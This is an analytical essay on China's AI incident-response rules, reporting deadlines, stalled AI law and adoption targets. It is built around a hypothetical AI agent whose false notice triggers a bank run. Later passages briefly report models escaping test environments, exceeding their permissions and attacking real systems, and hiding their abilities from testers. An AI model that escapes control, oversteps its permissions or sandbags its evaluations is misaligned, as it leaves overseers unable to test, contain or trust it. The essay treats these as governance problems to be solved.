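Suppose a provincial bank uses an AI agent to answer customers and send them notices. A software company in Nanjing runs the agent on a registered model. At nine one morning, the agent misreads a memo about repairs to cash machines and tells 80,000 depositors that withdrawals will stop on Friday. By eleven, people are queuing outside thirty branches. Officials would take this seriously, because frozen deposits at rural banks in Henan led to street protests in 2022.

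Before anyone can respond to an emergency, someone has to notice it. TC260 finished its emergency guide in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the guide says providers should form a response team, hold drills, keep keyword libraries and set up automatic alerts. Zhang and colleagues report that it also recommends real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But a keyword filter would probably miss this notice, since banks write about withdrawals all the time, and a branch manager might see the queue before any software raised an alarm.

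The response team then grades the incident. The guide has ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The draft had four grades of severity, based on the importance of the service and its data, the losses to the business and the harm to society. A false notice that costs the bank little by itself could therefore still get a high grade because of the queues. The team stops the agent, investigates, repairs the fault and tests the service before restoring it.

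Under the guide, incidents at Level 3 and above need an immediate report, and milder ones need a routine report. If TC260 numbers the levels as the national plan does, with 1 as the worst, only the mildest incidents qualify for a routine report. The guide is a recommendation, but the CAC's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set deadlines. An ordinary company has four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office. An operator of critical infrastructure, which the bank may well be, has one hour to tell its regulator and the police.

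Those deadlines are short by international standards. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours in New York, and two days under the European Union's voluntary code for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the American and European deadlines apply specifically to advanced AI, while the Chinese ones cover harm to networks, data and the services that run on them. The Nanjing company could argue that nothing was broken, because its computers worked and the agent only wrote something false. That argument would be risky when people were queuing in the street, but the rule doesn't clearly exclude it.

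Local officials have a separate duty to report to their superiors. The national plan forbids them to delay, falsify or conceal information, and they must immediately report anything that could grow into a major emergency, whatever its current grade. The ban on concealment is needed because an official who reports a bank run, for example, may also have to explain how it started.

The bank or the software company can switch the agent off at once. If the company refuses to fix a serious problem, regulators can suspend the service under the 2023 chatbot rules. The Cybersecurity Law provides a much broader power. To deal with a major public-order incident, the State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area, which could cut off the agent but also stop every mobile payment in the city.

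But switching off the agent does not disperse the depositors. The *Emergency Response Law*, which the legislature revised in 2024, divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public-order incidents (社会安全事件). The false notice is arguably an information security incident, which the national plan classes as an accident and for which the CAC coordinates the national response. A crowd demanding its money is a public-order incident, for which the Ministry of Public Security does so. The drafters expected emergencies to overlap and told officials to handle them together, but did not specify which of these two bodies would lead.

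The provincial Party committee and government would normally take command of a major emergency, and their city counterparts would take command of a smaller one. For the most serious emergencies, the Party leadership and the State Council can set up a national headquarters that includes military departments. Officials should promptly publish a brief account of the facts and normally hold a press conference within 24 hours, though a bank run can develop faster than that.

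No AI emergency seems to have gone through all these steps yet, though the robotaxis that stalled in Wuhan came fairly close. The industry ministry already has a trial emergency plan for data security incidents in its own sectors, with a chain of command and four grades of incident. An equivalent state plan for AI would help settle in advance who leads and what counts as an AI emergency.

### Where the rules run out

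The bank's case is relatively easy because a Chinese company runs the agent and wants it to stop. Other cases are harder:

| Where the model runs | Who could stop it | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|
| A registered service in China | The provider, or regulators through the provider | The provider, if the harm is serious enough |
| A laboratory in China, before release | The laboratory | The laboratory, if the model causes a serious network incident; no clear duty for a near miss |
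| An open-weight model on a private computer in China | Its user, or police who find the machine | No provider to report it; anyone who learns of an emergency should call the police |
| A foreign company's servers | That company or its government | No one that Chinese regulators can easily compel |

If an anonymous user had sent the false bank notices using an open-weight model run at home, the CAC could have told platforms to block the messages and police could have looked for the sender, but there would have been no provider to suspend. If the model ran abroad, China could block traffic from its servers, but a model able to rent new servers might soon regain access.

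On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world that year and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them, Sina Finance reported. Wang wanted countries to coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. These are sensible proposals, but they give Chinese officials no power over servers in other countries.

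The laboratory case is more surprising, because the state could deal with it by making a rule. Suppose a model in a Beijing laboratory escapes its test environment and an engineer disconnects it before it reaches anyone else's computers. The developer temporarily lost control of the model, but it was not part of a public service and did no outside damage. The developer apparently has no clear duty to tell anyone, although other laboratories would badly need to know how the model got out.

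Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at the industry ministry's research academy, discussed this kind of gap in an October 2026 article for Xinhua. The academy had repeated some of the tests behind that year's escapes and found that, under particular conditions, certain leading models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu did not think this proved that AI in general was out of control or that any model had a will of its own. But Hu admitted that China needed better methods for testing models during development, judging dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring systems after release.

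Hu's remedies include a better system for reporting incidents, clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing, and independent tests of highly autonomous models before release. Hu warns that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for isolating its network. These recommendations are good evidence that experts inside the state system know about the gap, but they don't show that anyone has closed it.

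TC260's guide covers little of this. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) labels the guide a content control standard, although it also covers cyberattacks and tampering with models. The label is partly fair, because the guide's approach of monitoring a model's inputs and outputs suits chatbots better than agents.

Zhang and colleagues would add "frontier safety policies", in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, how strong an ability must be to trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. For example, a company might promise to move its model to an isolated network and postpone release if the model copies itself to another computer in more than one test in twenty. Zhang and colleagues compare such policies to building codes that prevent fires, whereas most emergency planning resembles a fire escape.

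China already has voluntary policies of this kind. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, promised to test models for safety before release. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in which crossing a "yellow line" calls for more protection and crossing a "red line" can stop a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory. That would deal with a powerful model before its public release, but only if the tests worked, and TC260 has since warned that some models hide their abilities from testers.

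### Why there is still no AI law

A general law could impose these duties, but Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped that title in 2025.

Scholars meanwhile wrote their own drafts. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 that would require a licence for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. Another group, which included Zhang Linghan, published a draft in March 2024 that placed special duties on "critical AI". This category included foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, above a certain level of computing power, size or use. This threshold could cover powerful models that the chatbot rules miss. A Zhejiang University team published another draft in October 2026. None of these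 drafts has legal force, and it isn't clear how much of them officials will use.

AI ranks low in the legislature's *2026 Legislative Work Plan* (全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划). The plan has 15 bills already under review, 19 due for a first review, and a reserve list of subjects for later. AI is at the end of the reserve list, in a phrase that also covers taxation, support for farming and online abuse. The plan refers to a "legislative project" on the healthy development of AI, with no commitment to a single law, and the timing of any review depends on circumstances.

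The State Council published its own plan on the same day in May and showed more urgency about AI. It called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). However, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), an official summary of both plans, mentions teachers, road traffic and childcare but not AI.

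Officials' promises became firmer over the year. In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised only faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). By 31 July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi was promising to speed up the legislative process for an "AI law", according to TMTPost. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, and on safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle.

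"Life cycle" may be the most important phrase in Wang's statement. If officials take it literally, the standards would apply from training until a company retires the system, so they could cover the model in the Beijing laboratory. But Wang is a deputy head of one NDRC department, and the statement set no date. The NDRC also doesn't control the legislature's agenda. At the legislature's usual pace, even a draft that reached it in January 2027 would probably not become law before the summer, and might take until the following spring.

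The official argument for waiting is that small, fast rules work better while the technology is changing. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that AI's uses vary too much between industries for a broad law to be precise, and that a premature one might contain little more than empty principles. Zhi would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. Local experiments and court cases can provide some of this knowledge.

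This approach has considerable merit because a law is much harder to correct than rules are. The CAC finalized its draft rules on companion chatbots in under four months, and changed several provisions that might have caused harm. Xu Anbiao, a member of the legislature's Standing Committee, told Global Times that writing AI legislation is difficult everywhere because legislators must balance regulating the technology with supporting it.

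However, ministry rules are a poor way to settle who pays when a developer, an app maker and a user each blame the others. Zhi wants a clearer division of that responsibility and would eventually move algorithm filing and safety assessments into higher-ranking legislation, so the case for waiting still leaves room for a law. Zhi also believes that China has already built the beginnings of a risk control system for the whole life of an AI product, which seems optimistic given Hu's account of the missing tests.

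Concern for industry is probably another reason for the delay. Zhi says the law should give innovation a prominent place, and considers rules on data access the most urgent need. In remarks that Huanqiu published in 2026, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng listed AI legislation under promoting scientific and technological innovation. Neither would necessarily oppose strict safety duties, but both evidently want a law that helps companies as well as restraining them.

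### Adoption targets and the case for control

The State Council's AI Plus plan, issued in August 2025 as *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, is much more definite. It aims to integrate AI deeply with six broad fields, including industry, consumption and public administration, by 2027. The adoption rate of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications is meant to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Companies are not required to adopt AI, but officials know that their superiors will measure adoption.

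"Safe and controllable" is one of the plan's principles, but the plan's headline targets measure only adoption and growth. In its March 2026 work report, the government then called for AI agents to spread faster, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026).

These targets are good evidence that the state puts growth ahead of safety. It has set dates for AI adoption but not for the AI law, and independent testing before release is still mostly a recommendation from experts. If safety came first, at least a few of the tests would probably be compulsory before the 2027 deadline.

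Officials would answer that the comparison is mistaken, because AI can't spread quickly unless people trust it and the state can control it. In July, Jiang Yi repeated Xi's image of the fast but steady horse. Xinhua reporter Sun Jing wrote that month that the faster AI advances, the stronger its safety floor must be, and that early warning and emergency response should be built into development from the start.

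Some evidence supports this argument. The reported freeze on robotaxi permits after the Wuhan breakdown also held back companies that were not involved. A better backup system in Baidu's cars might have spared the whole industry a delay of several months. Similarly, if an AI agent caused a run on a bank, that bank and its competitors would be slow to install new ones.

The argument is weaker for dangers that don't discourage customers. Training a model that deceives its testers need not reduce phone sales, so the wish for fast adoption gives people little reason to stop a laboratory from doing it. The value of control also becomes clear only after an accident, and the first accident with a very capable model could do much more harm than a traffic jam. The argument supports rules for such models, but China hasn't written them yet.

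The state will accept somewhat slower growth to address a danger it considers urgent, such as politically subversive content. When regulators softened the chatbot rules in 2023 to help industry, they left the political requirements largely alone, and companies still have to test for subversion before release. The state has not yet placed a similar burden on developers to prevent a model from escaping their control.
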